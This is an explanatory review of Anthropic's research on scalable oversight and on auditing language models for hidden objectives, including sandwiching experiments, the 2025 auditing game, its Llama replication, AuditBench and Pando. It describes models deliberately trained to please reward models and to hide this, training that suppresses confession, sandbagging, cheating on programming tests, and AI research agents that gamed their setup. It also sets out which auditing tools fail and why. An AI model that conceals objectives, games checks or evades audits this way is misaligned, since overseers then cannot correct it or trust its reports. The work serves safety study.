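# Anthropic's research on behavioral oversight and internal auditing of language models

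## The two approaches and the 2022 test of oversight through conversation

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, has spent several years studying how people can check an AI model that they have no good reason to trust. This is difficult because a good answer does not show why the model gave it. Training may have produced a model that aims at what its developers wanted, or one with a different aim that leads it to give the same good answers as long as somebody is grading them.

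The standard way of training assistants makes this a practical worry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. Developers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, so the process favors whatever scores well, including responses that merely looked right to the people comparing them.

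Behavioral (black-box) methods, such as interviews, trick scenarios and cross-examination, use only the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Internal (white-box) methods read or change the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. In Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, the company's alignment researchers ask whether models contain information that they do not give when asked. If careful questioning brings out everything that matters, researchers do not need internal methods.

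Two research problems draw on these methods. Scalable oversight means supervising a model reliably even when it knows or can do more than its supervisors. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviors. The problems overlap, but an overseer can get correct answers from a model without learning its objectives. Anthropic's 2022 experiment tested scalable oversight using only conversation.

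### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is hard to study in advance because the systems that worry people most did not exist in 2022, and because no human can score an experiment whose answers no human can judge. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 had absorbed enough medical text that it could plausibly have given a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit would, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra suggested "sandwiching" such a model between people less capable than it at the task and people more capable, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. The more capable group has to stay out of the training because its role is to check the result.

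The scariest failure on Cotra's list was the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves helpfully because it is in training and pursues something else afterward. She acknowledged that her projects "aren't specifically optimized for unearthing and correcting treachery", but hoped they would reveal milder forms of the problem while models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties. The experts can judge the task properly and will do so in good faith. The model has most or all of the knowledge the task requires but does not reliably use it. The non-experts understand what the task asks for but lack some of the knowledge needed to do it.

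The full design has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model without expert help, using whatever oversight technique is being tested, until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then compare the result with a model aligned under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often and how badly it fails. The goal is a technique that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop for a model that outperforms every expert.

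Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their first experiment. They used a fixed model, which participants could interact with only through dialog and could not retrain or inspect. They also used answer keys in place of experts, which limited the tasks to multiple-choice questions.

### Questioning the assistant

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that Anthropic had fine-tuned with RLHF to be helpful. One task came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from high school to professional level, many of which require specialized knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on texts of about 5,000 words. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer QuALITY questions given the 15 to 30 minutes it takes to read the text, so the researchers allowed participants only five minutes to make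 them non-experts.

The researchers hired ten people through the data-labeling company Surge AI, five per task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Participants could question the assistant however they liked and could reset the conversation, which wiped the earlier exchange from the assistant's context. They saw the correct answer after each question.

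The results exclude one person from each group. Working alone, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, far above the other participants and above any of the model's scores, so they hardly counted as non-experts. Excluding them is defensible, but it removes the people the assistant was least likely to help.

| Percent correct | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided humans, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
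| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Human plus model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Human plus model, four votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that Anthropic's preference model scored highest. People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than this method on both tasks.

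The teams closed about 55% of the gap between unaided humans and experts on MMLU and about 63% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues do not give these percentages, but they follow from the scores they report. On MMLU, the assistant added 18.2 points (75.4 minus 57.2), and the gap was 32.8 points (90.0 minus 57.2). On QuALITY, it added 28.2 points, and the gap was 44.9. The MMLU percentage is uncertain because the 90% expert figure is what the benchmark's creators supposed a committee of experts would score.

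According to their notes, the participants learned on MMLU to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked it for definitions before showing it the question, or asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between, to see whether its replies were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. Being able to check the story put them in a much better position to oversee the assistant than on MMLU, where they had only their own knowledge and more output from the same assistant.

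Access to the assistant also raised participants' average confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY, and some of that confidence was misplaced. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, weighting each by its confidence, the group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions and was right on 81% of them. On QuALITY it reached 99% on 89 questions and was right on 88%. That works out to about 16 of the group's 22 mistakes on MMLU being made at maximum confidence, and 11 of 14 on QuALITY. An overseer who acted only on the most confident answers would have gained two or three points of accuracy. The voting rule may be partly responsible, because it multiplies the participants' probabilities as if they were independent, although all four participants had questioned the same assistant.

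In one transcript, a participant opened three separate conversations and tested two of the choices as true-or-false statements, as the careful participants did, but still chose the wrong answer. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. The answer key lists authoritarian leadership, and the participant chose democratic. In the second conversation the assistant put democratic leadership first, and in the third it rejected the authoritarian option and credited a "participative" style. The two replies disagreed about which style had produced the least work, which might have been a warning. Starting a new conversation helps expose errors that change from one conversation to the next, but here neither reply put authoritarian leadership first.

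### Where the gain came from

A follow-up study gives reason to doubt that the participants did much to oversee the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that MMLU conversations leading to wrong answers were longer, averaging 5.6 human turns compared with 4.5 for correct answers. The gap was wider in a replication dataset from the same team, at 5.8 turns compared with 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. A person and a model working this way can outperform either one alone without the person noticing any of the model's mistakes, because the two know different things. That advantage shrinks as models come to know more of what people know.

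The turn counts alone cannot settle this, because people presumably also talk longer about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear on QuALITY. But Recchia and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 192 people, on questions in law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban that participants were unlikely to know anything about. Unaided, they scored 55%, barely better than guessing between two options. They then received instructions that included the 2022 participants' favorite tactics, questioned a GPT-3.5 model, and scored 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so involving people made the results slightly worse.

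Cross-examination did sometimes work. In 72 conversations, the participant got the answer right even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together information from different lines of questioning, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that a competently deceptive model, or one that was consistently mistaken, would not contradict itself.

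Their second study gave 106 freelancers a written answer from GPT-4 to each of 48 questions and about 20 minutes to check it through web research. The freelancers' accuracy was 73% to 74%, compared with 75% for the model's answers alone and 73% for a small group who did the research without AI. Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong.

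More structured protocols have done somewhat better, at least with human judges. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower, so it is probably fairer to compare the final scores, which were about nine points apart. With AI models as judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 significantly but gave no comparable gain in most other settings.

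Anthropic has also studied the problem with a weak model in place of the human overseer. In the experiment described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the weak model teaches a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's best performance that the training recovers, which is much the same measure as the 55% and 63% above. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of trying known methods on small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers, reached 0.97 after five more days, but their best method produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Some of the copies also gamed the setup. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The human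 researchers caught and disqualified these entries. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### What conversation leaves out

Bowman and colleagues wrote that their result was too weak to justify the method in high-stakes use. They also wrote that unambiguous multiple-choice questions are an unrealistic test, especially because such questions are common on the web, so the model had had something like practice at them. Showing participants the correct answer after every question also removed one of the hardest parts of oversight, which is deciding without an answer key whether a method has become reliable enough to use.

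Another limitation, the most important one for choosing between behavioral and internal methods, is that dialog elicits only what an RLHF-trained model will produce when asked. Bowman and colleagues thought the model likely held a good deal more, which other incentives or interpretability techniques (tools for working out what a model's internal computations represent) might bring out. They tried none of these. Participants had a chat window, and the study does not compare talking to a model with reading its activations.

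The 2022 test also did not look for hidden objectives. In the paper, a model is misaligned on a task if it performs poorly when asked plainly but would perform well after a moderate intervention, such as some fine-tuning or a few worked examples. The score was the number of correct answers, so a model with a hidden objective could have earned full marks on both tasks and would not have counted as misaligned. Testing whether auditors can find such an objective requires a model known to have one, so Anthropic deliberately trained one for its 2025 auditing game.

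## The 2025 blind auditing game and its replication

The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. It had been trained to do whatever it believed the reward model used in its training rated highly, whether or not that helped the user, a problem called reward-model sycophancy. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have a problem they want to study. Anthropic published the work in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, with Samuel Marks as first author.

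### Building the target

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which reports a later audit of the same model, describes two stages of training. In the first, Anthropic trained the model on text that included synthetic documents (texts invented to give a model a belief or behavior) about a fictional research paper. The fictional paper, attributed to a group at Oxford, catalogs 52 preferences that all RLHF reward models supposedly share. One is a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.

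In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model may add chocolate to a recipe for Caesar salad dressing and give a harmless explanation if the user asks why. The concealment itself fits the objective, because one of the 52 invented preferences is an extreme dislike of responses admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behavior (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

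Chocolate in the dressing is poor evidence of a hidden objective, because the training rewarded it directly and a model with 47 separate habits would add it too. The five preferences that Anthropic left out of the second training stage are better evidence. One is for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. Anthropic never trained the model to add these rhymes, but it added them more often as its training on the other preferences went on. Unlike a list of habits, a general tendency to please reward models predicts this, provided the model remembers what the fake paper said about them.

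Sheshadri and colleagues also tested preferences that appear nowhere in the training. The model reads some news articles, one of which attributes a new preference either to reward models or to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. It then answers a question about a different article. During training, the Haiku model's tendency to favor the reward models' preferences over the others grew by 11 percentage points.

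### Four teams and one target

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. According to VentureBeat, which interviewed two of the researchers for *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read responses through an API, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

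The three teams that succeeded had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so the game can't show which kind of access mattered. The successful teams also combined interpretability tools, behavioral tests and searches of the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability or any other single method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes their success as heavily reliant on the training samples.

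Differences between the teams could also have affected the results, but Anthropic could not rerun the game to find out. It acknowledged in July 2025 that human auditors cannot play again once they know the answer, that they vary in skill, and that recruiting enough of them for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. These problems were one reason it had AI agents replay the game.

All four teams also examined a model that did have a hidden objective, so the game could not measure false accusations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added innocent models to a similar game. Their auditors had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests to hide what they could do. After 160 person-hours with behavioral methods and some internal ones, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed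 a sandbagger and flagged all three innocent models, which the opposing team had given distracting quirks such as frequent double negatives. The quirks also caused false alarms in the internal methods. Anthropic's game did not test whether its three successful teams would have correctly cleared an innocent model with odd habits.

### Sparse autoencoders and the training data

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) received the most attention of the interpretability tools. It addresses the problem that the individual numbers in an activation rarely stand for anything a person would recognize. In Llama 3.3 70B, the model used for the later replication, an activation is a list of 8,192 numbers, and a concept such as chocolate is spread over many of them.

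An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero for any given piece of text. The decoder assigns each feature a fixed direction and adds up the directions of the active features, scaled by their strengths, to produce a reconstruction *ĥ*. In the simplest version, training minimizes

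‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

where the first term penalizes a bad reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features to get a good one. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

An SAE learns features that nobody specified in advance, so researchers work out what each one means by reading the texts on which it is most active. If those are all recipes with chocolate in them, they label it a chocolate recipe feature. The labels can be wrong, and the features can miss things that the model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic test with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

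For the auditing game, Anthropic had included the synthetic documents in the SAE's training text. An SAE trained this way could well learn features for the invented preferences, and an auditor who looked up the texts that most activate those features would find text about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE may then amount to a complicated search engine for incriminating training data.

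Anthropic's unblinded follow-up, in which researchers who knew the answer tried out individual techniques, gives this concern some support. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline. In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, Marks counted this against interpretability in general more than against SAEs in particular. He thought it was "easier to understand training data than we realized" without looking inside the model.

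Analyzing training data is neither a behavioral nor an internal method, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats it as a separate category of auditing. It is uncertain how much this analysis would help outside the game, where the training documents described the planted problem almost explicitly. A model that learned to please its reward model through ordinary reinforcement learning might have no such documents in its training data, and searching the data would then reveal much less.

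### Sampling outside the assistant role

One family of behavioral attacks exploited how chat models process conversations. The model treats a conversation as a single text in which a user and an assistant take turns, and it can continue that text from any point. Anthropic had trained the model to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but not when writing in other voices.

In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. "Sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans," Marks told VentureBeat. In third-person sampling, the model continues a passage about an assistant rather than a conversation. The passage might mention chocolate turning up in recipes where it doesn't belong, then stop just before giving the cause. Both methods are behavioral, but they require an interface that lets the model write something other than the assistant's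 reply, which ordinary chat products don't offer.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, on the original model, 1.2% of user persona samples and 11.4% of third-person samples revealed information about the reward-model biases. Even these low rates are useful, because an auditor can easily draw many samples. If the samples are independent, 100 simulated user messages give about a 70% chance of at least one revealing sample, and 20 third-person samples give a 91% chance. The auditor still has to recognize the revealing sample. Language models often invent things, so an auditor who doesn't know the answer could easily mistake a remark about an Oxford study for an invention.

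Any result from the unblinded follow-up has a similar problem. Taylor and colleagues also tried further methods after their game had ended, and they caution that success at that stage is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won. Auditors working against a deadline can try only a limited number of methods and settings, and they don't know in advance which ones will work.

### The replication on Llama

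In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a version of the model organism built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it on the same synthetic documents, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) in place of the original's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely relative to the other. To make the pairs, they generated six responses to each prompt, counted how many of the invented preferences each one satisfied, and paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest.

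The counts differ slightly from the original. The documents still describe 52 preferences, but the DPO stage uses 51, with 46 for training and 5 held out. The missing one is probably the dislike of admitting to flaws in RLHF, which has its own training stage.

In this last stage, adversarial training, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model not to confess its planted behavior when questioned. Claude devised ways of getting a confession and tried them on the model over several turns, sometimes writing the beginning of the model's reply. The researchers then used DPO again to favor responses that concealed the objective over those that revealed it. The model had confessed readily before this stage, but afterward its confession rate was close to zero, even when Claude knew about the planted behavior and asked about specific biases.

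The evidence for a general objective is mixed. DPO made the model act more often on both the trained and the held-out preferences. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead used plain fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses, the model acted on the held-out preferences less often than before. In the test with news articles, the Llama model shifted only a little, with largely overlapping error bars, whereas the Haiku model had shifted by 11 points. The two models share a set of behaviors, but the Llama model may have learned something closer to a list of habits than a general objective.

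Both sampling methods had worked on the Llama model before adversarial training. Afterward, their success rates fell to near zero, although the training had targeted only the assistant's replies. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each method 100 times, which is enough to show that third-person sampling got worse, since 100 straight failures would be practically impossible at its original success rate of 11.4%. The evidence for user persona sampling is much weaker, because a method that works 1.2% of the time has about a 30% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The study also leaves unclear why the Llama model was harder to audit, because the base model, the training method and the details of the adversarial stage all changed together.

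When the behavioral methods failed, Sheshadri and colleagues turned to an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on ordinary chat data, without the synthetic documents. They summed each feature's activity at the start of the assistant's reply across all the prompts in their DPO data, then inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, number 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias by putting a country's population in parentheses, adding needless decimal places, recommending a movie or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents, including their mentions of the Oxford study.

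Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game, so they say they don't know whether this would have helped an auditor. There are reasons to doubt it. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including a good deal of chemistry, and only partly to machine learning. An auditor who relied on its usual meaning would probably have labeled it "technical content" and moved on. One who noticed it responding to both population figures and movie recommendations could have guessed at a common cause. But connecting that cause to reward models depended on seeing the feature respond to the synthetic documents, which again requires the training data.

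### Later work on the replicated model

The public release allowed people outside Anthropic to try their own methods. An independent researcher's post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared 3,573 pairs of responses in which one conceals the objective and the other admits it. The post reports that 43 of 65,536 features differ significantly between the two kinds of response, though at least one of the listed features misses the post's own threshold. Some of the features track stock phrases, such as the assistant describing itself as an AI language model or praising the question. Several also differ when the original Llama model, which has no hidden objective, processes the same responses. At least part of the signal is therefore in the wording, and a reader could have found that part without an SAE.

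Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an "honest persona" into a small set of additional weights that they could switch on after the model had answered, to review the answer. The persona flagged 96.6% of responses that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of clean ones, for an overall accuracy of 96%. Their abstract contrasts this with "near 0%" for earlier methods, which is the rate at which models confessed. A model that never confesses is still right about every clean response, so its overall accuracy in this test is 50%.

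A fairer comparison is with the ordinary Llama model, which read the same responses with no inside knowledge and flagged 46.1% of the bad ones, so many of the biases were evidently visible in the text. The persona still caught about twice as many bad responses, and some of its reviews gave the actual reason, such as "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". Unlike the teams in Anthropic's game, though, it had a hint, because the persona's instructions described the kind of misconduct to look for.

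Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked more open-ended questions. They too added a small set of weights (an adapter), trained on hundreds of other models with known planted behaviors, to make a model describe what it had learned. Across 100 generic questions, the replicated model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers stated that the model was trying to score well with a reward model, so an auditor would have had a longer list of odd habits but no explanation for them.

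## What each tool adds when AI agents do the auditing

An AI agent can replay an auditing game without remembering the answer, so researchers can run the same audit many times with and without a tool and compare the success rates. Anthropic published its first comparison of this kind in July 2025, using the Haiku model from the human auditing game as the target.

### Rerunning the 2025 game

The auditor was an investigator agent, an AI system that could chat with the target, search its training data and inspect its activations. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis, so Anthropic also ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

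Pooling helped less than one might expect. If runs are independent, four agents that each succeed 13% of the time have a 43% chance of at least one success. A larger pool should have done better, so the agents probably made the same mistakes, or the system often failed to select the correct finding.

Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data, which Anthropic called key to winning, may have helped in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on text that included the planted documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. This supports their worry that the SAE was mainly a way to search the training data.

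Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game. The company took measures against overfitting but warned that the results might still be unrepresentative. It also found that agents struggle in ways people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor as much.

### Reading activations as text

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produces a written description of an activation, so nobody has to label features. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation *h*, inserted into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a short text *z* about it. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes

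E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output and E is the average over many activations and the texts written for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the text readable. They tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

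Invented details are a bigger problem. In one example from Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLA's output included a false claim that a prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". An auditor can catch that error by reading the prompt, but can't check a claim about what the model was trying to do this way. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighboring tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

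For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text without the planted documents, then gave them to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without access to the target's training data, the agent found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA. Anthropic reports a rate under 3% without the NLA, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found descriptions of the behavior as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the behaviors.

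This result is better evidence for internal methods than the game with human auditors, because the agent could not have found the answer in the training data. The NLA was not trained on the planted documents, although it began as a copy of a model that was. An auditor could also start an NLA from a copy of a real model, so this advantage seems fair.

The choice of layer is harder to defend. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same target had found a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, their explanations mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read and might have to train several NLAs, each of which requires reinforcement learning on two full language models.

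The grading rule had also changed. A report won if it established that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. The 2025 grader had given too little credit to reports that established this from the model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to credit them. They needed a change like this to test whether an agent could win without the documents, but it favors the tool they were testing. Two of the researchers calibrated the new grader by scoring 22 reports by hand and adjusting the rubric until it matched their judgments. Because the rubric, the auditor and its software had all changed, the 12% to 15% isn't comparable with the 13% from 2025.

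The NLA mattered much less when agents could search the training data. When they could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the planted documents, they did well with search alone and the NLA added nothing. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. They did worse with the complete training data, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The NLA did help in that setting.

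The NLA helped agents explain odd behaviors they had already seen, but it too did not significantly increase the number they found. By contrast, the introspection adapters tested on the Llama replication listed 16 behaviors but never gave the motive.

### AuditBench

A tool that works on this one target may not work on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 targets built by several training methods. Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy.

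The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document training, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had supposedly shown the behavior. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method fine-tuned the model on conversations with the confessions edited out. The stronger one, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the planting and suppression methods gives four versions of each of the 14 behaviors.

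In a March 2026 blog post on the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before KTO, the last training stage, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and could always chat with the target. The researchers tested it with chat alone and with each of 12 additional tools, running each setup 16 times per target, for a total of 11,648 audits. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor would still have to decide which guess was right. As in the human game, every target in AuditBench has a planted behavior.

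| Tools available to the agent | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are behavioral. Text completion and user sampling work like the third-person and user persona sampling of the 2025 game, and prefilling supplies the first words of the target's reply. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results. Without the second model, the three techniques did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, holds conversations that start from a list of scenarios. Many of its default scenarios give the model a chance to commit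 sabotage, so they were poorly suited to finding behaviors like flattery.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five internal tools, including an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens converts an activation partway through the model into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Unlike an NLA, an oracle receives a question, so it may produce a plausible answer based on the question instead of the activation.

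The other two tools used steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes. For honesty steering, the researchers subtracted the target's activation after a deceptive answer from its activation after an honest one. Calling this difference *v*, they replaced each activation *h* at one layer with

*h* + 0.75*v*

to push the model toward honesty. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted its time on false leads. The second version calculated *v* from prefills that tended to draw out confessions, and it worked much better.

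The five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with the same training against confession. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points compared with chat alone.

Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on document-trained models with the weaker adversarial training and 82.6% on those with KTO. These models learned their behavior from documents, and text completion has them write something like a document, so the tool may often have reproduced an approximation of the training text. If so, it has much the same weakness as the SAE in the 2025 game. On transcript-trained models with KTO, the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse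 than chat. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar pattern for a method that analyzes how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The method did well on AuditBench's document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on the transcript-trained ones.

### Why good evidence goes unused

One target model expresses skepticism toward AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the document-trained version with the weaker adversarial training, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. With activation oracles, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. It succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion,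 neither of which uses the model's internals, so it did not need the internal tools to find this behavior.

The SAE gave a similar clue about a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognizes the test cases. The clue was a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

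A tool may produce evidence that someone who knows the answer would recognize, yet an agent may do no better with the tool than without it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Recognizing evidence for a known behavior is easier than thinking of the behavior in the first place. Agents also neglected useful tools, and never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

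Other tools distracted the agents from questioning the target. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned it about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but identified the one preoccupied with animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

Because of this gap, AuditBench can't cleanly separate the value of internal information from the effect of how an agent receives it. The agent could give the scaffolded behavioral tools a hint, and they generated new prompts to follow it up. The SAE, the oracle and the logit lens always returned results from the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent could not direct them at a suspicious reply, as the agent with the NLA could. This might help explain why no internal tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers,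 since nothing in a generic prompt would lead the model to represent them internally. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent therefore found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with the weaker adversarial training.

### Telling internal evidence from better questioning

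Even when an internal tool improves an audit, better questions might have achieved the same improvement. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and built a benchmark to control for it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned a false one based on unrelated facts.

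The auditor sees ten of a model's decisions and has to predict the rest. It may also receive the output of one tool. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an internal tool can add. Let *D* be the observed decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best achievable accuracy, then

Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

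where *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If a truthful explanation has given the rule away, *I* is close to zero and no internal tool can help much, however well it works.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
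| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

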